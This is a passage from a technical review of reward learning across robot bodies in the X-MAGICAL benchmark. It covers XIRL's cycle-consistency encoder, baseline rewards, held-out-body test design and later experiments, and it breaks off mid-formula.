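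MAGICAL's variants were designed to catch this kind of mistake, and they can be combined with changes of body. The software page for *x-magical* lists a single task with four bodies and every MAGICAL variant except the slight shift in starting positions. It describes both the body and the variant as ways to test new combinations of familiar elements. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) tested both changes together, using a version of the arena that also randomised visual appearance. A reward learned from three bodies in the original arena was used to train the fourth body in the altered one, or the reverse. A failure in such a test is harder to interpret because both the body and the arena have changed, so the test is best run alongside others that change only one of them.

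### Measuring the gap between bodies

Zakka and colleagues describe the embodiment gap in two ways. First, they mapped how often each body visited each part of the arena over all its demonstrations, using squares 0.1 units wide. They mapped where the blocks went in a similar way. The maps clearly show the gripper's wider coverage but do not quantify it.

Their second measure is the length of the demonstrations, given in the table above. The order makes sense, since bodies that move fewer blocks at a time take longer. The exact values are harder to accept, because they conflict with the time limits in the same paper. The gripper's average of 110.8 steps is above its limit of 100. The long stick's average of 48.0 is below its limit of 50, but its standard deviation is too large. If no attempt lasts more than 50 steps and the average is 48, the standard deviation can be at most

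√[(50 − 48) × (48 − 0)] ≈ 9.8

and the paper reports 28.5. Some of the long stick's demonstrations must therefore have run well past 50 steps.

Zakka and colleagues do not explain the conflict. They mention turning off the time limit for one set of illustrations in which a person steered the agents, but the 1,000 demonstrations per body came from trained policies. Perhaps those policies also ran under a longer limit than the one used in the tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (2023) later described the released data as approximately 50,000 steps for each agent, which doesn't resolve the conflict. That total fits 1,000 long-stick demonstrations, but 1,000 gripper demonstrations averaging 110.8 steps would contain about 110,800 steps.

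The ranking of the bodies is therefore more trustworthy than any ratio between them, including the 2.3 for the gripper against the long stick. Anyone using the suite should count the frames in the videos and check the time limit in the installed version, because the limit affects the final scores as well as the description of the data. If a competent gripper needs 111 steps on average, a 100-step test would cut off many attempts that were going well, and a good reward would look worse than it is. Running the demonstrator's policy under the test's time limit would show whether this happens.

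Even with correct figures, both measures describe trained policies, so they mix the effect of the body with the effect of how well each policy was trained. A gripper whose policy had never learned to hold a block properly would also be slow and wander widely. Sending identical commands to each body, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem because it involves no policy. For the gripper, the designer can keep the fingers open and send only the two commands that the gripper shares with the sticks.

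Neither measure covers appearance, which matters a great deal for a reward computed from images. A simulator makes it easy to freeze a scene and swap one body for another while leaving every block in place. The change in the learned reward's score then shows directly how much the reward depends on the body's appearance. *XEWorld* (2026) likewise changes only the robot when testing networks that generate video of a robot carrying out given commands, and it calculates distances between robots to quantify how hard each case should be.

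### A comparison with real videos

Zakka and colleagues also recorded real demonstrations, called X-REAL, in which someone moves five pens into one cup and then into another. The 93 videos cover nine embodiments. Three use bare hands: one hand with five fingers, one hand with two, and two hands with two fingers. The other six are ski gloves, kitchen tongs, a pair of costume lobster claws, tweezers, a grabber for distant objects, and a set of clamps. A single camera on a tripod filmed the scene, and the demonstrators did not try to move like a robot.

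The differences in speed are larger than in the simulated suite. The five-fingered hand took 10.8 seconds on average, the tweezers 27.8 and the clamps 38.1. The strategies differ too, as in the earlier example of the hand and the two-fingered gripper. The images are also much more varied than coloured shapes on a plain background.

But X-REAL cannot support the full transfer test because it contains only recordings. An agent with tweezers cannot train on the learned reward, and there is no simulator to count the pens. Researchers can only compute the reward on recorded videos and check whether it rises when the task is going well. Zakka and colleagues did this with a reward learned from all nine embodiments, so even the new videos showed hands and tools that were already in the training data. A person also controlled every tool, so the dataset varies the hand much more than the rest of the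 body. Researchers can use X-REAL to check whether a method handles real images, and X-MAGICAL to test whether a reward can train a new body.

### Different kinds of new body

With only four bodies, it matters which kinds of difference they cover. *AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2025) sets out three kinds in a suite of 18 simulated robots. In interpolation, the test robot has the same arrangement of links and joints as the training robots but different dimensions. In composition, it combines parts that the training robots had separately. In extrapolation, it has a different structure from the training robots.

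They also calculated how similar each test robot was to its training robots. They described each robot with a list of numbers for the shape, position and joints of its links, then took the cosine of the angle between the lists, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and smaller when they are less similar.

| Kind of test | Training bodies | Test body | Average similarity |
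|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Ten versions of a simple three-joint arm | A new version | 0.80 |
| Interpolation | Ten rescaled Panda arms | The original Panda | 0.76 |
| Composition | Simple pushers, and a UR5 industrial arm with various end pieces | UR5 with a stick | 0.47 |
| Composition | A flat pusher that pushes, and a UR5 with a stick that reaches | UR5 with a flat pusher, pushing | 0.49 |
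| Extrapolation | Sticks, linked bodies and other simple shapes | A chain | 0.45 |
| Extrapolation | Nine arms of various designs | WidowX arm | 0.42 |

Parakh and colleagues tested policies trained on hand-written rewards, running them on the new robot without further practice. Their success rates therefore don't predict how well a learned reward would transfer, because a test of reward transfer lets the new body practise. But their results do show how far a similarity score can be trusted. The policies generally did better on the simple interpolation arm than on robots with low similarity, but the score was a poor guide among the harder cases. With the UR5 and its stick, policies did well at pushing but badly at reaching, while the opposite happened with the chain, although the two similarity scores are almost equal. The score also leaves out mass, friction and motor strength, so two robots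 with the same geometry but very different motors would count as identical.

In these terms, three of the four X-MAGICAL tests are interpolation, because the held-out stick has the same structure as the two sticks still among the demonstrators. This is true even of the long stick, which is longer than both. The fourth test, which holds out the gripper, is extrapolation. The suite has no test of composition, but a designer could add one with a fifth body, such as a long stick with the gripper's fingers on its front edge. If the demonstrators were the original four bodies, only the combination of parts would be new.

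A single average over the four bodies would therefore mostly measure transfer between sticks. *XEWorld* avoids a similar problem by reporting results for its two held-out robots separately and never averaging them.

### What one task cannot show

A method may succeed at sweeping with all four bodies because it is good at separating tasks from bodies, or because sweeping makes this easy. At the end of a sweep, the three blocks sit in a coloured zone and the agent takes up only part of the picture, so the finished scene looks much the same whichever body did the sweeping. When the task is to hold a door open, the robot has to stay in contact with the door and so remains part of the finished scene. A reward based on pictures of success would be more likely to depend on the body there. The opposite results for reaching and pushing in AnyBody are another reason to include at least two tasks that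 place different demands on the body. Some newer benchmarks for large reward models, such as *RoboValue* (2026), vary the robot across a list of tasks.

A second task would also allow a more realistic test. Ai and colleagues distinguish between a robot that is entirely new and one that has done other tasks but not this one. The second case is more common, since engineers with a new robot often have some recordings of it doing something, and those may show how it looks and moves. X-MAGICAL can't test this case because its only task is sweeping, so any recordings of the held-out body would show the task being tested. The held-out body is therefore completely new to the reward, which makes the test strict.

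The same distinction applies to scenes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives the example of training data that shows a human hand in both a laboratory and a kitchen, but a robot only in the laboratory. Putting the robot in the kitchen then tests a new combination of a body and a place that both appear in the training data. The paper recommends that researchers report whether a result required no target data, some calibration, or full retraining, and how much target data they used.

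The reward in X-MAGICAL can fairly be called "zero-shot", meaning that it was learned without examples from the target body. The policy trains on the target body from the start, so it would not count as zero-shot under any definition.

Information about the held-out body can also reach the reward through the researchers' choices. Learning a reward involves settings such as the number of video frames to sample, and the natural way to choose them is to see which values work best. Zakka and colleagues list the ranges they considered but don't say which bodies they used to decide. When every body takes a turn as the held-out one, any of them could have influenced the settings. A designer can solve this by keeping back one extra body and training it only after all the settings are final.

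## Learning the reward that will be tested

Zakka and colleagues turned demonstrations into a reward with XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning). The method trains an encoder on videos of the demonstrators and averages its output over the videos' final frames to represent the finished task. It then scores a new image by how close the encoder's output for that image is to the average. Like the state-only rewards discussed earlier, this reward does not take actions as input.

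A simpler reward would be 1 when the task is finished and 0 otherwise. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, calls this inefficient because the agent gets no guidance until it succeeds, and offers distance to the goal as an alternative. But the distance has to reflect progress, and pixel differences may not. Two images of the arena can differ by only a few pixels yet show different stages of the task, and the same stage looks different when the robot has a gripper instead of a stick. Most of the work in XIRL goes into building a space where images close to the goal show a nearly finished task.

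### Matching frames there and back

The training method was developed in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) to line up videos of people doing the same thing, such as pouring a drink. One person may reach for a teapot and another for a wine bottle, but both videos contain key moments such as the first touch and the lift. Labelling these moments by hand is slow, so temporal cycle-consistency (TCC) looks for frames that match in both directions. It takes a frame from one video, finds the closest frame in a second video, and then finds the frame in the first video closest to that one. If that is the starting frame, the match is consistent.

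Closeness here means distance between embeddings, another name for the features that the encoder φ computes from each frame. Picking the single closest frame is an all-or-nothing choice, and training needs something that changes smoothly as the encoder changes. TCC therefore uses a soft nearest neighbour, a weighted average of all the frames in the other video in which closer frames count for more. Let the first video have embeddings u₀, u₁, … and the second v₀, v₁, …. For frame t of the first video, the soft nearest neighbour is

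ṽ = Σ αₖ vₖ, where αₖ = exp(−‖u_t − vₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖u_t − vⱼ‖²)

The way back uses the same kind of weights, and gives an average frame index μ:

μ = Σ βₖ k, where βₖ = exp(−‖ṽ − uₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖ṽ − uⱼ‖²)

The loss for this frame is the squared error (μ − t)². Training adjusts the encoder to lower the average loss over many frames and pairs of videos. Zakka and colleagues pool the videos of all the demonstrators, and the method doesn't need labels for which body appears in which video.

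In a small example, each embedding is a single number. The first video has three frames, at 0, 1 and 2. The second has only two, at 0 and 2, as if it skipped the middle stage. The middle frame of the first video is equally far from both, so its soft nearest neighbour is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. This equals the middle frame's own embedding, and the first video's other two frames are equally far from it on either side, so μ = 1 and the loss is 0.

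Now suppose the encoder puts the second video's frames at 0 and 0.2, so that it hardly distinguishes the start from the end. For the last frame of the first video, at 2, the weights α are about 0.32 and 0.68, and the soft nearest neighbour is 0.14. Going back from there to the first video, the three frames get weights of about 0.66, 0.32 and 0.02. The average index is 0.36 instead of 2, and the loss is about 2.7. Training can reduce the loss by moving the second video's final frame towards the first video's final frame.

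For the encoder, Zakka and colleagues use a ResNet-18, a standard image network, already trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They replace its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers, then train the network on batches of four videos, with 40 frames from each. They divide the squared distances by a temperature of 0.1, which makes the weights favour close frames more strongly. In the second example, this raises the loss from 2.7 to 4.0, because the last frame then cycles back almost entirely to the first. Training takes under half an hour on one graphics card.

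### What the matching loss leaves open

XIRL simplifies the original loss by using only the squared error in the average index μ. This average can be right even when the weights β are spread over the whole video. For example, putting half the weight on the first frame and half on the last gives an average in the middle. Dwibedi and colleagues' preferred version of the loss also penalises this spread. On videos of pouring, a simple classifier using the embeddings from that version identified the phase of the action in 91.8% of frames, against 86.2% with the squared error alone. A score for how well the matches kept their order in time, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.61 to 0.85. Zakka and colleagues don't list the version with the penalty among the settings they tried, so it would be an obvious change to test.

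Neither version enforces order directly. *Representation Learning via Global Temporal Alignment and Cycle-Consistency* (2021) points out that the loss checks each match independently. If the second video's embeddings ran 2, 1, 0 while the first's ran 0, 1, 2, every frame would still cycle back to itself. Such a reversal usually doesn't happen because similar pictures get similar embeddings, so a full zone in one video tends to match a full zone in the other.

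A more serious gap is that good matching doesn't guarantee that distance to the goal measures progress. Suppose both videos have embeddings 0, 3 and 1, in that order. At a temperature of 0.1, every frame returns to itself with almost no loss. But the goal is at 1, so the start is one unit away and the middle of the task is two units away. A reward based on this distance would fall as the agent moved from the start to the middle. Researchers therefore have to check whether distance measures progress in the trained encoder.

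Zakka and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. They mapped the embeddings from four short-stick demonstrations in two dimensions. The paths overlapped, and distance to the goal corresponded well to progress. Such maps preserve close neighbours better than long distances, so their plots of the reward itself are more convincing. In the real pen videos, a five-fingered hand that left the pens in the first cup ended with roughly half the reward of a completed attempt. In a simulated drawer-opening task, an arm that hit the drawer without opening it still received partial reward for approaching. Partial reward helps an agent that is just starting to learn, but it also means that a failed attempt can earn a fairly high reward.

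### From distance to reward

After training, the experimenter freezes the encoder and computes

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

Here φ(s) is the embedding of the current picture, and g is the average embedding of all the demonstrations' last frames. The scale κ is the average distance from their first frames to g. If that distance is squared too, a typical starting scene scores about −1 and a finished one about 0. Dividing by κ doesn't change which policy is best, but it keeps the rewards in a range that suits the learning algorithm.

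Averaging the last frames works if the finished scenes of different bodies lie close together. If the sticks' finished scenes were at 0 and an equal number of gripper scenes were at 2, their average, g, would be at 1, where there is no finished scene. A half-finished scene near 1 would then score better than a finished one. This is less of a risk in the sweeping task, because the finished scenes look much alike.

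A held-out body raises a related problem, since its unfamiliar appearance may shift all its embeddings. Suppose the demonstrators' embeddings run along a line from 0 at the start, through 2 with two blocks in the zone, to 3 when all three are in and the task is done. If the new body shifts every embedding at right angles to this line, every squared distance to the goal grows by the same amount, by Pythagoras' theorem. That doesn't change the ranking of strategies when all attempts have the same length. But if the new body shifts every embedding by 1 along the line, two blocks land at 3 and three blocks at 4. Since the goal is at 3, the agent gets the highest possible reward for leaving one block outside. Swapping bodies in a frozen scene, as described earlier, would reveal this problem before any policy training.

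### What the reward favours over a whole attempt

The agent maximises the sum of the rewards over an attempt, so it matters how long it spends at each distance as well as where it ends up. Suppose that −r(s), the cost of each step, is 1 at the start, ⅓ with two blocks in the zone and 0 with all three. Over 100 steps, with no discounting, some possible strategies cost:

| Strategy | Calculation | Total cost |
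|---|---|---|
| Two blocks in by step 10, then stop | 10 × 1 + 90 × ⅓ | 40 |
| All three blocks in together at step 60 | 60 × 1 | 60 |
| All three blocks in together at step 20 | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| Two blocks in by step 10, the third at step 90 | 10 × 1 + 80 × ⅓ | 36.7 |

A slow body that needs 60 steps to bring in all three blocks together earns more reward by bringing in only two, while a fast body that needs 20 steps earns more by bringing in all three. The same reward function can therefore favour an incomplete result for the slow body, even if it describes progress perfectly.

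The break-even point in this example is step 40. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zakka and colleagues use, early steps count more, so the break-even point drops to step 32. It also depends on the time limit. With the long stick's limit of 50 steps and no discounting, all three blocks would have to be in by step 23 to beat a quick partial sweep.

The last row of the table shows that the problem is limited, because an agent that can still fetch the third block does better by fetching it, however late. Stopping at two blocks is best only if the quick sweep makes the third block unreachable, for instance by jamming it in a corner, or if fetching it temporarily raises the distance. If the distance rose from ⅓ to more than ½ during a 60-step trip to fetch the last block, the agent would do better to stay where it was. This could easily happen with a reward that depends on the robot's position.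 But in a successful attempt that Mattson and colleagues examined, XIRL's reward kept giving a positive signal even while the agent moved away from the zone to collect more blocks.

The simulator's own reward has the same weakness when used for training. Mattson and colleagues describe it as the fraction of blocks in the zone at each step. Keeping two of the three blocks there from step 10 onwards earns 90 × ⅔ = 60, while keeping all three there from step 60 onwards earns only 40. Training on the true reward can therefore also produce a policy that leaves a block behind. Scoring only the final state avoids this, because three blocks in the zone always score higher than two.

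Later methods change the reward. *Dejavu* (2025) describes an agent that was rewarded at every step for resembling a target image. The agent could exploit this by "vibrating in place" near a similar pose, so the remedy includes a term that rewards it only for getting closer. *TimeRewarder* (2025) uses the change in estimated distance to the goal as the reward, a form closely related to potential shaping. Without discounting, the total reward for an attempt is therefore the starting distance minus the final distance. This total is ⅔ for two blocks and 1 for three, regardless of when they arrive.

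*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) keeps the distance term but adds a bonus when a classifier classifies the task as finished with high confidence, because several unfinished states can lie close to the goal. In the example above, an agent that finishes at step 60 would collect the bonus for 40 steps, so any bonus above 0.5 per step would make finishing the better choice.

The sign of the reward also matters if an agent can end an attempt early. XIRL's reward is never positive, so an agent could increase its total reward by ending the attempt early, perhaps by driving out of bounds. If the reward is positive and attempts end at success, an agent could collect more by staying just short of the goal. Fixed-length attempts remove both incentives.

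### The rival rewards

Zakka and colleagues compared XIRL with several other methods for making a reward from the same videos. The methods differ mainly in which images the training treats as similar and what it assumes about timing.

| Reward | What training treats as alike | Assumption about timing |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL | Frames of two videos that match in both directions | Videos share key moments, at any speed |
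| ImageNet features | Nothing in the demonstrations | None |
| Goal classifier | The last frames of all videos | Frames well before the end are unfinished |
| LIFS | Frames of two bodies at the same point in time | All bodies work at roughly the same rate |
| TCN | Neighbouring frames of one video | Frames further apart show different stages |
| SimCLR | Two altered copies of one frame | None |

The ImageNet baseline uses a ResNet-18 trained to classify photographs, with no training on the sweeping videos. It tests whether general visual similarity is enough. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) gave this idea some support. It built rewards from pre-trained features and a few human demonstrations, and used one to train a real robot to open a door, but it also found intermediate steps in the demonstrations and combined their rewards. XIRL's encoder also starts from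 ImageNet weights, so comparing it with this baseline shows how much the training on demonstrations adds.

The goal classifier learns to tell the last frame of each video from earlier ones, and its estimated probability of success serves as the reward. Zakka and colleagues took the earlier frames from at least five steps before the end, since a demonstration may continue briefly after the task is done. Training does not push the classifier to score a scene with two blocks in the zone higher than one with none, because both count as unfinished.

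The detector in X-MAGICAL was based on a system for plugging parts into sockets, which Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues described in *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position* (2018). They acknowledged that their detector gave no smooth measure of distance to the goal, so they used human demonstrations, including the actions, to help the robot find the socket. The robot occasionally exploited false positives, so they required two separately trained detectors to agree before giving a reward. They also recorded deliberate failures, such as inserting only one prong of a clip. The X-MAGICAL version is a weaker test of the approach than the original system because it had no failed attempts to learn from and no second detector.

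Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017) introduced LIFS in *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*. They took two simulated arms that had both learned one skill, paired the states that the arms reached at the same time step, and trained an encoder for each arm so that paired states had similar features. They then used the features to help one arm learn a new skill from the other. Pairing by time is a poor fit for the sweeping task. Even if the videos are rescaled to the same length, a long stick may be pushing three blocks together at the halfway point, while a gripper has delivered one and is returning for the second. Gupta and colleagues recognised this problem and also tried dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses sequences to align them, but Zakka and colleagues used the simpler pairing.

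LIFS can also satisfy its pairing rule by giving every image the same features. To prevent this, it trains decoders to reconstruct the input from the features, but Zakka and colleagues still had to stop training early. TCC's loss already penalizes identical embeddings, because every frame would then cycle back to the middle of the video and frames near the ends would have a large loss.

*Time-Contrastive Networks* (Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCN. The main version uses video of a scene from two cameras, drawing simultaneous images together in feature space and pushing images from other moments apart. The single-camera version instead draws together frames within 0.2 seconds of each other. The original reward compares the robot's image at each step with the demonstration's image at the same step, so a gripper would have to keep pace with a demonstration by a long stick.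 Zakka and colleagues replaced this reward with one based on distance to the average goal, as in XIRL.

That change makes the comparison with TCN especially useful, because both methods then use the same reward formula and differ in how they train the encoder. TCN only compares frames within one video, so its loss doesn't require a stick and a gripper at the same stage to have similar features. But the comparison used single-camera TCN, which Sermanet and colleagues found weaker than the two-camera version. A simulator could easily supply a second view.

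*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two copies of an image by random cropping, colour changes and blurring, then trains the encoder to match them among all the other images in the batch. Because every other image counts as different, training pushes apart the finished scenes of two videos, although a goal average requires them to be close together. Zakka and colleagues tried one encoder trained this way on their own videos and another trained on ImageNet, but only for the long and medium sticks. XIRL also uses crops and colour changes, but applies the same ones to every frame of a video, so the changes between frames still come from the task.

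### What XIRL itself assumes

XIRL needs no labels for frames or bodies, but every demonstration must succeed. A failed attempt would add an unfinished scene to the goal average, and TCC would tend to match its ending with those of successful attempts. Mattson and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when training videos included failures.

The method also depends on the new images resembling the training videos. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* applied XIRL to videos of people and used the reward on a simulated robot arm. The reward stayed low even in successful attempts, probably because the simulated images lay far from the goal in the embedding space. The paper's alternative keeps the TCC loss and the distance reward but replaces each image with the positions of the objects and the distances between them. Protopapa and colleagues also remove the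 robot from this description. They wanted to focus the reward on the objects, not to transfer it between bodies, but the change also prevents the reward from depending directly on the robot's appearance. Differences in strategy remain, because the description of three blocks moving together still differs from that of one block moving alone.

Those differences cast doubt on the assumption that the videos share key moments. Every sweep starts with three blocks outside the zone and ends with three inside, so the first and last frames have clear matches. In between, a gripper's video may show one block in the zone and two outside for many steps, while a long stick's video may never show this. The two-frame video in the first calculation had a simple gap of this kind, and the soft average handled it by falling halfway between the two frames. At a temperature of 0.1, however, moving the middle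 frame from 1 to just 1.1 shifts its soft nearest neighbour to 1.96. The frame then cycles back to the end of its video, with a loss of almost 1.

The assumption is even weaker when bodies can complete parts of a task in different orders. If one robot lays all the forks before the plates and another lays the plates first, their half-finished tables don't match. The only key moments the videos are sure to share are the empty table and the finished one.

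## Training a held-out body on the learned reward

Policy training shows whether XIRL's assumptions hold well enough for a body that the encoder has never seen. To test this with the gripper held out, Zakka and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Set aside the gripper's 1,000 videos and train the encoder on the 3,000 videos of the three sticks.
2. Compute the goal average g and the scale κ from the sticks' videos, then freeze the encoder.
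3. Place a gripper with an untrained policy in the arena. At each step, the encoder turns the picture of the scene into a reward, and soft actor-critic uses that reward to improve the policy.
4. Pause at regular intervals, let the gripper attempt the task without learning, and score the attempts with the ground-truth reward.
5. Repeat the policy training with new random seeds, which change things like the network's starting weights. Then return to step 1 and hold out another body.

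Each body spent its first 5,000 steps taking random actions, and after that the algorithm made one update per step. Every 5,000 steps, Zakka and colleagues ran 50 test attempts in which the policy took its average action instead of drawing one at random. They averaged the results over five seeds. The long stick trained for 75,000 steps in total, the medium stick for 225,000, and the short stick and gripper for 500,000 each.

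The test can run on a desktop computer with one graphics card. With up to five seeds running in parallel, training took 27 minutes for the long stick and just under four hours for the gripper, so testing one reward on all four bodies takes about ten hours.

Zakka and colleagues describe training an encoder for each held-out body, but they don't say whether each seed had its own. If all five seeds shared one encoder, the spread between them reflects random variation in policy training but not in reward learning. Encoders train quickly, so a designer can easily train a new one for each seed.

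### What XIRL achieved on each body

In the same-embodiment tests, agents trained on XIRL's reward learned the task in fewer steps than agents trained on the other learned rewards. In the cross-embodiment tests, Zakka and colleagues compared XIRL's reward with TCN, LIFS and the goal classifier, and concluded that it generalised "significantly better" to new bodies, although they reported no statistical test. They presented these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

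*Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* does give a score for XIRL on each body, next to its own method, TR²-GPT2:

| Body | XIRL | TR²-GPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Medium stick | 88.1 ± 2.9 | 96.9 ± 1.5 |
| Short stick | 81.4 ± 3.4 | 79.0 ± 3.6 |
| Gripper | 72.3 ± 4.0 | 63.3 ± 4.3 |

The paper does not specify whether the XIRL scores come from the same-embodiment or the cross-embodiment setting, so we can't tell from them how much performance fell when a body was held out. The order of the bodies suggests that the scores mainly reflect how hard it is to sweep with each one. Both methods did best with the bodies that can move several blocks at once. TR²-GPT2 learns to follow a scripted plan in which a moving point drags the blocks to the zone one at a time, yet the short stick and the gripper, which work most like that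 point, scored lowest. The gripper's lower score compared with the long stick is therefore not evidence that the reward transferred less well to the gripper.

A better measure of transfer is the difference between two scores for the same body, one with a reward learned from its own demonstrations and one with a reward learned from other bodies. If the gripper reached 72% with the second reward, that would be almost no loss if it had reached 75% with the first, but a large loss if it had reached 95%. Zakka and colleagues ran both tests but did not report the difference as a number.

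Success with the long stick can prove little about a reward, because even a reward that has learned nothing about sweeping can help that body. Zakka and colleagues found that a SimCLR encoder trained only on ImageNet photographs did much better with the long stick than one trained on the sweeping videos, and they note that this body is the easiest to train. With the medium stick, both encoders did badly and XIRL did much better. The medium stick was therefore better at separating good rewards from bad ones, though it is a weak test of transfer.

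The score also depends on how success is defined. The ground-truth reward is a fraction of blocks, but Zakka and colleagues report the test results as a "success rate". A gripper that always leaves one of the three blocks behind would score 67% if that rate is the fraction of blocks, and 0% if success requires all three.

### How a held-out body can influence the result

A held-out body is most likely to influence the reward through hyperparameter tuning. Zakka and colleagues considered between 5 and 50 video frames, embeddings of 32 to 128 numbers, and 2,000 to 30,000 training iterations. They judged encoders by how well policies learned from them. If those policies controlled the held-out body, the settings were partly fitted to that body.

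With four bodies, a designer can avoid this without building a fifth. To prepare for the gripper test, the designer learns a reward from two of the sticks, trains the third on it, and repeats this for each stick. The designer then uses the settings that work best on average to learn the final reward from all three sticks, and tests it on the gripper once. Preparing for all four held-out bodies takes twelve such trials for each combination of settings, so the designer can compare only a few combinations.

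How long to train also depends on the held-out body. Zakka and colleagues gave each body a different number of steps because the bodies converge at different rates, which they could only discover by training them. A short run also penalises slower rewards: if training on the long stick stops at 75,000 steps, a reward that needs 100,000 will look like a failure. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* avoided this choice by giving every body 500,000 steps. The long stick's shorter time limit for each attempt raises a similar problem.

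Goal images can leak information about the held-out body more directly. XIRL computes its average goal without pictures of that body, but some methods that Mattson and colleagues tested assume "privileged access" to a set of known goal states. If that set included pictures of the held-out body, such as a gripper beside three swept blocks, the reward would already contain information about what success looks like with that body.

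The ground-truth reward can also leak into the choice of which policy to report. A 500,000-step run has about 100 test points. If the policy's true success rate were 80% throughout and each test point used 50 new attempts, the best of the 100 results would typically be about 92%. Reporting the last test point, or choosing one by the learned reward, avoids this inflation.

Adding the ground-truth reward during training would defeat the purpose of the test. Zakka and colleagues say they did not use it to train their XIRL policies, but suggest that others could combine it with the learned reward. But *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* lists XIRL among earlier methods that used environment reward to improve performance, so anyone rerunning the test should check the code. The TR²-GPT2 scores above come from training that added a small ground-truth reward for success at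 the end of each attempt, and the gripper also received an extra stage of fine-tuning.

### Later experiments in the same arena

Other researchers have reused X-MAGICAL with different inputs, demonstrators and training. Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, used it to test a method called UDIL, which can learn from a single demonstrating body. The experiments differ as follows:

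| Source | What the new body's training reward used | Demonstrators | Bodies tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zakka and colleagues | Images | Three other bodies | All four |
| *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* | Positions of the objects | Three other bodies, in an arena that looked different | All four |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Nine numbers from the exact state | One other body | Gripper and long stick |
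| *Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* | A scripted plan and a success signal | None | All four |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* | The task's own reward | Three sticks, for pretraining only | Gripper |

*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* changed both the body and the arena's appearance. When the reward was learned in the original arena, XIRL's success rate was 0.35 with the gripper and 0.56 with the long stick. The paper's own reward, which uses object positions, reached 0.58 and 0.99. The long stick is the easiest body and reached 100% with XIRL in the table of scores above, so XIRL's 0.56 here is probably due mostly to the arena's new look.

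The altered arena complicates the comparison because it also varies the size of the blocks, which changes the physics a little. Another complication is that the position-based reward took its positions directly from the simulator during policy training, so it didn't have to recognise anything under the new colours, whereas XIRL did. In the reverse test, with the reward learned in the altered arena, the position-based reward did better on three of the four bodies.

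Franzmeyer and colleagues removed appearance from the problem by computing the reward from the 16 numbers that describe the scene. UDIL selects the numbers that matter. It collects pairs of states that lie 15 steps apart in the demonstrations, then makes false pairs by pairing states at random. For each number, it estimates the mutual information between the number's values in the two states and the pair's label, which measures how much those values help to tell a real pair from a false one. It then ranks the numbers and cuts the list where adding another contributes little.

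This procedure kept nine numbers: each block's two coordinates and its distance from the zone. It dropped the robot's position, heading and distance from each block. The reward increases as the nine numbers get closer to their average values at the end of the demonstrations.

This reward ignores the robot, so two bodies that leave the blocks in the same places get the same score. The experiment therefore tests whether recordings of one body are enough to set the reward's parameters correctly, and whether a different body can learn from that reward. Learning from it is not trivial, because the reward gives no credit for approaching a block.

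In the main test, the gripper and the long stick each learned from the other's demonstrations. Franzmeyer and colleagues used six seeds and doubled the training time because the policies had not converged. Both bodies scored close to the maximum, and UDIL also beat XIRL when these two bodies learned from other single demonstrators.

Those scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Franzmeyer and colleagues measured performance by the blocks' average distance from their targets, which is almost what the learned reward measures. A policy that did well on one would nearly always do well on the other, so counting the blocks in the zone would have been a more independent check. They also applied XIRL, which was designed for images and several demonstrators, to the state numbers with one demonstrator, and left its other settings unchanged. Its lower scores here are therefore little evidence of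 how well the original method works.

The same paper includes a harder test with three simulated legged robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah. Their states contain different variables, so UDIL has to learn a mapping from the new body's state to the variables it selected for the demonstrator. It learns this mapping and the policy together, against a classifier trained to distinguish the new body's movements from the demonstrator's. The hopper and walker covered about half the distance they covered when trained on their true rewards, and the half-cheetah covered about 13%.

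These robots are entirely new bodies, but the reward isn't frozen, because the classifier that supplies it keeps changing as it is trained on more of the new body's behaviour. The settings also varied between learners, which suggests some tuning on the bodies being tested. The mapping's learning rate was ten times lower for the walker than for the other two, and only the half-cheetah's mapping included a constant offset.

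Franzmeyer and colleagues also varied how many numbers UDIL kept to describe the demonstrator. With three, the reward had so little detail that the hopper and half-cheetah could find their own strategy, which was to lie on the floor and push themselves forward. With six or more, they moved more like the demonstrator but generally did worse.

*Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* used the arena for a different purpose, to learn visual features from videos of the three sticks. It trained a network to predict which scenes an agent would reach if it were pursuing a given goal. The gripper then learned from 10,000 recorded gripper steps, which included the commands and the task's true reward, without practising in the arena. Some of these recordings came from an expert gripper, so they already showed how to do the task well.

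When features were learned from videos of other bodies, only the paper's own method performed well, while two rivals that had worked with gripper videos did not. This shows that a representation can transfer to a new body, but it is not evidence about a learned reward, because the gripper was given the true reward. Control and reward learning also favour different features. The paper found that some rival features occasionally failed to track the agent's position, which led to poor control, whereas UDIL's reward worked well after discarding that position.

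### XIPER and the thicker bodies

*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of reward, XIPER, which scores how closely the learner's video resembles an expert's. Both of its parts stay frozen during policy training.

The first is a video prediction model trained on recordings of the expert. Given the previous 16 frames, it estimates how likely each possible next frame is. The second is a translation model that redraws an image of the learner as an image of the expert. It learns from recordings of both bodies acting at random, with no need to pair up their frames. If oₜ is the learner's image at step t and T is the translation, the reward is

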